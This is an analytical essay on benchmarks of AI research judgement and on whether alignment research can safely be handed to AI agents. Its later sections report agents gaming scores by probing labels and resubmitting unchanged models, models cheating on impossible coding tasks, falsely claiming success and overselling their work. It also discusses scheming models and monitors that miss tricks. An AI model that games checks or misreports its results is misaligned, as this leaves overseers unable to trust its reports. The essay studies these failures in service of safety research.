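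Some of Todd's evidence is more about use than quality. Spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled in 2026. Books that are more than a quarter AI-generated make up about 20% of titles and 10% of revenue, so on average each earns less than half as much as other books. His evidence on ability is more useful. GPT-5.4 completed none of a set of realistic legal tasks in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% of them in November. Neither kind of evidence measures research judgement, which other researchers have tried to test directly.

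### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored the proposals for each question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

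At first, the researchers' preferences between two proposals matched 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements that a researcher had revised after discussion and felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements of this kind where the two scores were at least two points apart. For the 92 pairs that remained, they estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time.

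Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, agreed 60% of the time. The other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did not clearly beat chance. The test had so few pairs that the margin of error is about ten points either way, so even Fable 5 was only narrowly better than guessing. Fable 5 scored 48% on the lowest effort setting, and it was the only model that improved with more reasoning in both versions of the test.

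Some of the models' mistakes were systematic. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the probability a model gave to its choice by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as its overall accuracy of 60%, the model was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. A critic this much worse than chance would train a policy to write the proposals that researchers like less.

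The human standard is also imperfect. Researchers had about 18 minutes to judge each set of three proposals, then 12 minutes to discuss them. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a reader doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The people could at least correct each other's misreadings, which the models had no chance to do. Nobody carried out the projects, so the test cannot show whether the proposals researchers preferred would have led to better research.

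### Designing experiments

A second benchmark, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), measures results instead of opinions. It defines research taste as choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, but it sets the problem and tests only the other two abilities.

The model being tested describes an experiment to a separate coding agent, which is the same for every model and for human participants. The agent writes all the code, runs the experiment on a single H100, a powerful AI chip, and reports a score on a validation set. The model then designs the next experiment. After at most 40 hours of chip time, a hidden test set determines the final score. The eight tasks include choosing data for pretraining and modelling human preferences. Twenty-four experts attempted the tasks under the same limits, with at least two on each task, and the best human attempt at each became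 the baseline.

The main measure is the compute multiplier:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{chip hours the expert needs to reach a given score}}{\text{chip hours the model needs to reach the same score}}$$

A model that needs 20 hours to match an expert's 40-hour result has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its average run cost $282, while an expert's cost $9,123, including salary.

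Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of their final results, measured relative to the expert's, doubled only every 14.6 months, and its growth did not speed up. The two rates can differ because experiments have diminishing returns. Suppose an expert scores 0.95 after 20 hours and 1.00 after 40. A model that scores about 5% higher throughout will match the expert's final result after 20 hours, so a 5% better result counts as a multiplier of 2. The three-month figure describes how quickly models are getting better at saving computing time, and overstates how quickly their solutions are improving.

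The models mostly combined and adapted known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 submissions, and it found no component that was new to the literature in any of them, or in the human submissions. The experts were still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest of them first measured how much scores varied between identical runs and then ignored improvements smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

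### What happens without a score

Claude Opus 5 did about as well as chance on *TASTE* but roughly matched the experts on four *TasteVal* tasks, with a multiplier of 1.12. Both results come from the same model, so a difference between models cannot explain why they differ.

*TasteVal* gives the model a score after each experiment, so the model can try another idea if one fails. In *TASTE*, the model judges work that nobody has done, and the only measure of success is whether people agree. In Greenblatt's ranking, *TasteVal* belongs with the tasks that models can check themselves, and *TASTE* belongs with those that nobody can check easily.

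Jaffe and Sherburn also tested how much the score matters. They made versions of four tasks in which the model had no validation set and did not know how the final score would be calculated.

| Model | Compute multiplier with scores | Without scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.12 | 0.54 |

Each multiplier fell by half or slightly more. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the comparison is unfair to the models because the experts had used the versions with scores. If the halving is real, it equals about three months of progress at the recent rate, which supports Todd's view. Both models built their own test sets in almost every run, but Opus 5 was better at it. It often chose public data that it expected to resemble the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused parts of its training data, which often predicted the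 real score poorly.

Progress looks slower when models have to judge an experiment before it runs. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. By late 2026, models had closed half the gap between repeating the last score and making the best possible prediction. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of it around October 2030. So most of the rapid improvement may come from learning faster from results, and less from better judgement beforehand.

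### Judging arguments

Philosophical arguments are hard to judge because people disagree about the conclusions. LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) avoids this problem by measuring how well models judge the quality of an argument, whether or not its conclusion is true. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,461 arguments against 560 positions in decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. Experts rated each argument using a detailed rubric, and models rate the same arguments.

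According to Epoch AI, a model's score is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the average expert rating. Because the score is a correlation, rating every argument ten points too high would not lower it. Cooper and colleagues put the highest realistic score at about 85, based on how much experts disagreed about roughly 50 arguments that four to six people rated independently.

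The best models are still well below that score, but they have improved steadily. In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues roughly estimated that progress would begin to level off near the ceiling in about a year. Todd extrapolates the trend since 2023 and expects models to match experts in the first half of 2028. Emery Cooper rated nearly all the arguments, so a model could raise its score partly by learning one researcher's standards. But the experts agreed with each other much more than with the models, which suggests that those standards are not merely personal.

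The wider index includes two other tests. One has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory with definite answers, and Fable 5 gets 98% of them right. The other checks whether a model's stated beliefs are consistent, for instance whether it ever considers "A and B" more likely than A alone. Models remain well below the ceiling on that test, as they do on LMCA. Within this one field, models do much better on questions with an answer key than on the rest, although the questions may also differ in difficulty.

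### Research tasks at OpenAI

Real research work includes tasks of many kinds. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how well its coding agents handle the work that its researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the share of tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
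|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. But researchers choose which tasks to give agents. These figures understate the progress if researchers assign harder work as agents improve, and overstate it if researchers learn to avoid the tasks where agents fail.

Success also varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Ease of checking does not obviously explain this difference, because developers can test such code for speed and correct output, while deciding whether a training run looks healthy takes some judgement. However, realistic tests of the code may need many expensive chips, and the coding tasks may be harder.

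### How pass-or-fail verdicts hide progress

METR added tasks that require judgement to its suite in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). One task was to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

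A result of zero shows that models can't yet do a task well enough, but not whether they are getting closer. In an informal test, an AI safety researcher asked 12 models released over about three years to reproduce an early debate experiment. In that experiment, two programs take turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit. One argues for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and a judge that sees only six pixels picks the winner. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct version and counted how many each attempt met.

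The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, even though almost every attempt failed until GPT-5. OpenAI's o3, for example, wrote mostly correct programs with subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the two debaters cooperate. If the attempts were graded only as pass or fail, the ability would seem to have appeared suddenly.

Simple arithmetic produces the same pattern. Suppose a model meets each of the 14 requirements independently with the same probability.

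| Chance of meeting each requirement | Average number met | Chance of meeting all 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.0 | 0.006% |
| 80% | 11.2 | 4% |
| 90% | 12.6 | 23% |
| 95% | 13.3 | 49% |
| 99% | 13.9 | 87% |

Most of the improvement in the middle column comes before much appears in the final column. Proposals that METR's staff reject may be getting better in the same way. The test also suggests that a task can seem impossible to check because the attempts are so bad. In 2023, nearly all the attempts failed nearly everything, so no checklist would have done much to distinguish between them.

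However, this was only one assignment, and the researcher could list its requirements because a published paper had already reported the experiment. Nobody can write such a list for a research direction whose value is still unknown.

### What benchmarks leave out

A task with a good benchmark is already partly checkable, which weakens benchmarks as evidence of progress on tasks that are hard to judge. Wei's benchmark evidence had the same problem. Todd writes that he finds rapid progress almost everywhere he looks, but he can only look at tasks that someone has found a way to measure. Models may be improving more slowly on tasks that nobody knows how to score.

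Every substitute for the missing standard leaves something out. *TASTE* and LMCA use expert opinion, so they cannot reward a model for identifying something the experts missed. *TasteVal* uses measured results, but on problems its designers chose because they are quick and reliable to score. *TastyBench*, an earlier benchmark, tested whether models could predict how quickly papers would gather citations. Models did badly, but the benchmark's designers suspected that citations were a flawed measure of good research.

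Progress on the skills that benchmarks leave out could greatly affect when AI surpasses top human experts. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a forecast posted on LessWrong, separates two kinds of research taste. One is knowing which small-scale results will hold at large scale, which researchers can eventually check. The other is knowing whether a metric tracks anything valuable, which is much harder to check. If both improve at the same rate, the forecast date for AI that outperforms top human experts is June 2027. If the harder kind improves at a sixth of that rate, the date moves to February 2029. The one-sixth rate is an assumption, and none of these benchmarks measures the actual rate.

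### What the trends show about transfer

Models have improved for years on LMCA, which has no exact check. This rules out the strongest form of the pessimistic view, that models improve only where exact checks exist. The scores cannot show how much of the improvement is transfer from mathematics and code, because developers can also train models directly on hard-to-judge tasks, using human preferences, rubrics or judging models. Better pretraining and longer reasoning may also contribute.

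Developers can use a benchmark to train models. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that simple fine-tuning can bring out a model's ability to evaluate conceptual arguments, and suggests developing reward models this way. If developers do so, scores on LMCA may rise because models have practised judging arguments, even without any transfer from training on easily checked tasks. The questions in *TasteVal* are kept secret so that models can't memorise them, but developers can still train on similar ones.

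The *TasteVal* multiplier has grown faster relative to general ability since GPT-5.2 appeared in December 2025. It has doubled with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability, compared with every 15.7 points before. We would not expect such a sharp change if general ability transferred steadily to this skill. Developers may have started training models on experiments, or the models may have become good enough to learn from long series of results. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that companies may not yet be training for experimental taste at all, in which case its growth is a by-product of other training.

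Developers could test these explanations by measuring one frontier model's research judgement before and after the training stage that uses only verifiers. They would also have to say which hard-to-judge tasks they had trained it on before that stage. None of the benchmark results includes such a comparison, so the small controlled experiments remain the better evidence on what causes transfer, even though their models are much weaker.

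## Can safety research be handed to AI if its results are hard to judge?

Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend. AI companies expect models to do a growing share of it, because human researchers may be too few and too slow to keep up once AI speeds up the development of new models. A wrong result in alignment research could lead a company to release a dangerous model in the belief that it is safe, so the quality of the critic matters more here than in almost any other field.

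### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

In a November 2024 post on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, Leike distinguished crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have a clear standard of success that experts agree on. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper's findings imply, have no such standard, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

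*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that people judge some fuzzy tasks very well. Few of us could define exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but nearly everyone recognises one. The harmful cases are those where human judgement is systematically wrong. For example, physicists in the 19th century widely believed that an ether carried light waves, despite a lack of evidence. The paper classes writing with the fuzzy tasks that people judge well. If that is right, models' progress at writing is weak evidence about their research judgement.

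### Leike's case for optimism

Leike, now at Anthropic, argues in his 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved* that the problem nevertheless looks increasingly solvable. He had grown nervous in early 2025, when models trained heavily with reinforcement learning often cheated on tests and lied. Anthropic measures such behaviour by automated auditing, in which one model tries to get another to misbehave in an invented situation and a third judges the transcript. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was much better aligned by this measure than Claude Opus 4, released six months earlier. Fairly simple additions to the training data had almost eliminated one kind of misbehaviour.

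Leike concedes that this is alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Anthropic spent much of 2025 looking for ways to supervise hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. Leike guesses that reasoning doesn't help with the fuzzy tasks for which Anthropic had labels.

He thinks developers can work around this by building a model that is as good at alignment research as they are and that they trust to do it, rather than aligning a superintelligence themselves. They can follow the model's work because it is in their own field. Much of that work already has a metric to improve, such as an audit score. Where it doesn't, he would write a rubric, let agents optimise against it, and refine it until it was hard to exploit.

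Developers could make up for models' poor research taste by training them on examples of good taste. They could also let agents try many ideas, filter the findings, and have the agents replicate the most interesting ones many times. Even if both approaches failed, automating the engineering would free most of the researchers' time, since decisions that need taste take up little of it.

Replication catches accidents, such as a lucky random seed, but if an experiment measures the wrong thing, every replication will repeat the mistake. Filtering also needs someone who can recognise a good finding, and in *TASTE* most models could not clearly beat chance at choosing between research proposals.

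Others dispute that current models are well aligned. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

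### An experiment with automated researchers

Anthropic tested part of this plan on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model's labels train a stronger one. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that Anthropic chose this problem because it has a single objective score, the share of the performance gap that the stronger model recovers, so agents can tell whether an idea worked. A general solution might also help developers train models on fuzzier tasks, which people judge unreliably.

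Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a place to run experiments, a shared forum and a server that scored their predictions. Each copy started with a different, deliberately vague direction. The task was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer, using a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Two of the human researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods and had recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, with 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

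One of their methods, which recovered 78%, estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong about each example. It combines that estimate with the strong model's initial prediction to correct the label, trains the student on the corrected labels, and then uses the student's predictions to correct them again.

The agents' best method also worked on data they had not optimised against, recovering 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in code. Their second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but worsened performance in code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the score rose by half a point, which could be chance. They tested only one method and used a crude way of reading the model's preferences, so this failure is weak evidence against the approach.

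The agents also gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. In mathematics, one ignored the teacher and told the student to choose the most common answer. In code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some changed a single prediction and resubmitted the set to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. The researchers disqualified the cheating they detected, but the agents could still submit as often as they liked and keep whatever happened to score well. The 97% is therefore probably somewhat too high, and the result in mathematics is better evidence that the method works.

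High average accuracy can also hide dangerous errors. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) examines cases where the student becomes confidently wrong in its teacher's blind spots. If the teacher stands for a human supervisor, these are the errors the supervisor is least likely to notice.

Anthropic does not present the agents as general-purpose alignment scientists, because most alignment problems have no such score. It suggests that the bottleneck in research could move from proposing ideas to evaluating them.

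### From one score to ten known faults

In a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 agents designed training methods to reduce ten known faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each fault, the agents optimised the geometric mean of their progress on three to five benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scores 0%, whereas an ordinary average would give 53%.

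For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Using several measures therefore seems to help improvements generalise, at least for faults that researchers already know how to measure.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each developing an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven faults the researchers worked on. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy scores.

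In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Within about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 was optimising against the same audit, so this result is less reliable than the results on unseen benchmarks.

Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. Claude Opus 4.8 both powered the agents and did the final review of suspected cheating, so it may have missed tricks that it does not recognise as cheating. Chen and colleagues also note that new or rare faults have no benchmarks, which leaves agents with nothing to optimise.

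### How honest agents could produce a wrong safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues set sabotage aside by assuming that the research agents are not scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal. In the plan they examine, each generation of agents helps people estimate the probability that the next generation is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the company deploys the new model.

Safety is hard to measure because developers cannot risk giving a possibly dangerous model the chance to do serious harm and seeing what it does. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and signals from inside the network, and someone has to judge what these imply about the new model. If people systematically misjudge this, agents trained on human approval will learn to misjudge it too.

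Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in research done by AI agents to be harder to spot than those in human research. Training for approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents can produce more work than reviewers have time to read, and they may eventually use arguments that no human can follow. Once agents design their own metrics, a flaw in one metric will affect all the research that optimises it.

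The overall assessment can be wrong even if every study is sound, because the studies may share an assumption. Suppose reviewers initially put the chance that a model is scheming at 20%. Each study is three times as likely to give a reassuring result if the model is safe as if it is scheming. Now add a 10% chance that all the studies rest on the same false assumption, in which case reassuring results are equally likely whether the model is safe or scheming.

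| Reassuring studies | Chance of scheming if the studies are independent | Chance of scheming with the possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 0.0004% | 2.4% |

Reviewers who treat ten studies as independent would estimate the risk at about one in 240,000, when it is actually about one in 41. A thousand more studies of the same kind would barely lower the actual risk. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share assumptions, but human reviewers can too, and so can any studies that use the same method.

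Developers could try to train agents to do better by using a related task that is easier to score, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the agents learn to design better tests. But this training is only as good as the existing tests, and developers cannot confirm that the skill has carried over unless they can judge the new designs. They could also break the assessment into smaller questions, as debate does, but experts will still disagree about some of these, such as how relevant an experiment on a weaker model is. Existing methods also do not combine uncertain, correlated answers well.

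The plan could fail in this way, but the argument includes no estimate of how likely that is. The likelihood depends partly on how much of the research needs this kind of judgement.

### Which alignment research can people evaluate?

In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it.

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example in alignment |
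|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | a quantitative score | lowering a model's rate of reward hacking |
| Normal science | experiments, predictions and replication | testing whether a method of oversight helps judges |
| Conceptual research | thinking and arguing | deciding which threats a safety plan must cover |

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about normal science because people have a good record of evaluating it in fields such as physics and biology. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to solve the same evaluation problems elsewhere. He worries most about conceptual research. Philosophers and forecasters often disagree for decades because no experiment settles the question.

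He therefore proposes to automate the empirical work first and use it to improve the evaluation of everything else. For instance, agents could run many experiments on debate or on tools for reading a model's internal activity. People could then evaluate both the research and the process that produced it. We already do this with human colleagues, whom we trust partly because we have reason to believe they are trying to get things right.

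Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that, at least until AI matches the best human alignment researchers, this route needs no major conceptual advance that experiments can't test. But he accepts that a safety case, the argument that a particular system is safe enough to use, is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgement of risk. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about this step.

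### Where the two sides part

Leike's plan relies on repeated attempts and replications, which help most when their errors are independent. But in the weak-to-strong experiment, agents that started from the same instructions soon settled on similar approaches. In the follow-up, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. This did little harm because the benchmarks exposed bad ideas, but fuzzy work has no comparable check. *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows* (2026) found that agents reviewing their own work mostly rated it highly even when it had failed. A reviewer built with a weak-to-strong method was better at telling failures from successes, so developers can restore some independence by training critics differently.

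Fuzzy judgement is also hard to isolate. A reader commenting on Leike's essay objects that such judgement is needed throughout the research process, including in decisions about how to structure code, what to plot and which patterns to mention. Suppose a project involves 200 such decisions, each with a 0.5% chance of a serious error. The chance of at least one serious error is 63%, and perfect checks on 20 of the decisions would lower it only to 59%. A defender of the plan can reply that most of these decisions hardly affect the conclusion and that people will still review the important results. This reply works if reviewers can tell which decisions matter.

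The sides also disagree about whether people will discover bad work in time. Leike expects a gradual transition in which developers adjust their safeguards with each new model. Developers found and reduced the misbehaviour during 2025, which supports his view. Bowkis and colleagues reply that such correction works only if people can survive the mistakes, and that developers may discover a sufficiently capable model's error only after deployment. Leike himself warns that automated research could leave little time to work out how to align superintelligence.

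Partial checks can be enough when a developer is looking for better training methods, because many bad ideas are tolerable if one good idea passes varied tests. They are less adequate for deciding whether to deploy a model, because the overall judgement has to be right and one unnoticed false assumption can undermine it. Anthropic's experiments are good evidence that agents can find better training methods, but they did not test whether agents can judge if a model should be deployed.

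Bowkis and colleagues propose ways to test whether AI can be trusted with safety research whose results are hard to judge. Researchers could give agents the records of finished projects whose results are too recent to be in the training data, and see whether the agents reach the right conclusions. They could have non-experts use AI help to judge work that experts can already evaluate reliably. Agents could also condense a large body of research into a few new studies for people to check. The score would depend on how well another agent could predict the original conclusions from those studies.

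The most direct test would be for one team to hide errors in research papers and another team, with help from agents, to try to find them. The share of errors the second team missed would give developers some idea of how far to trust a reassuring assessment.
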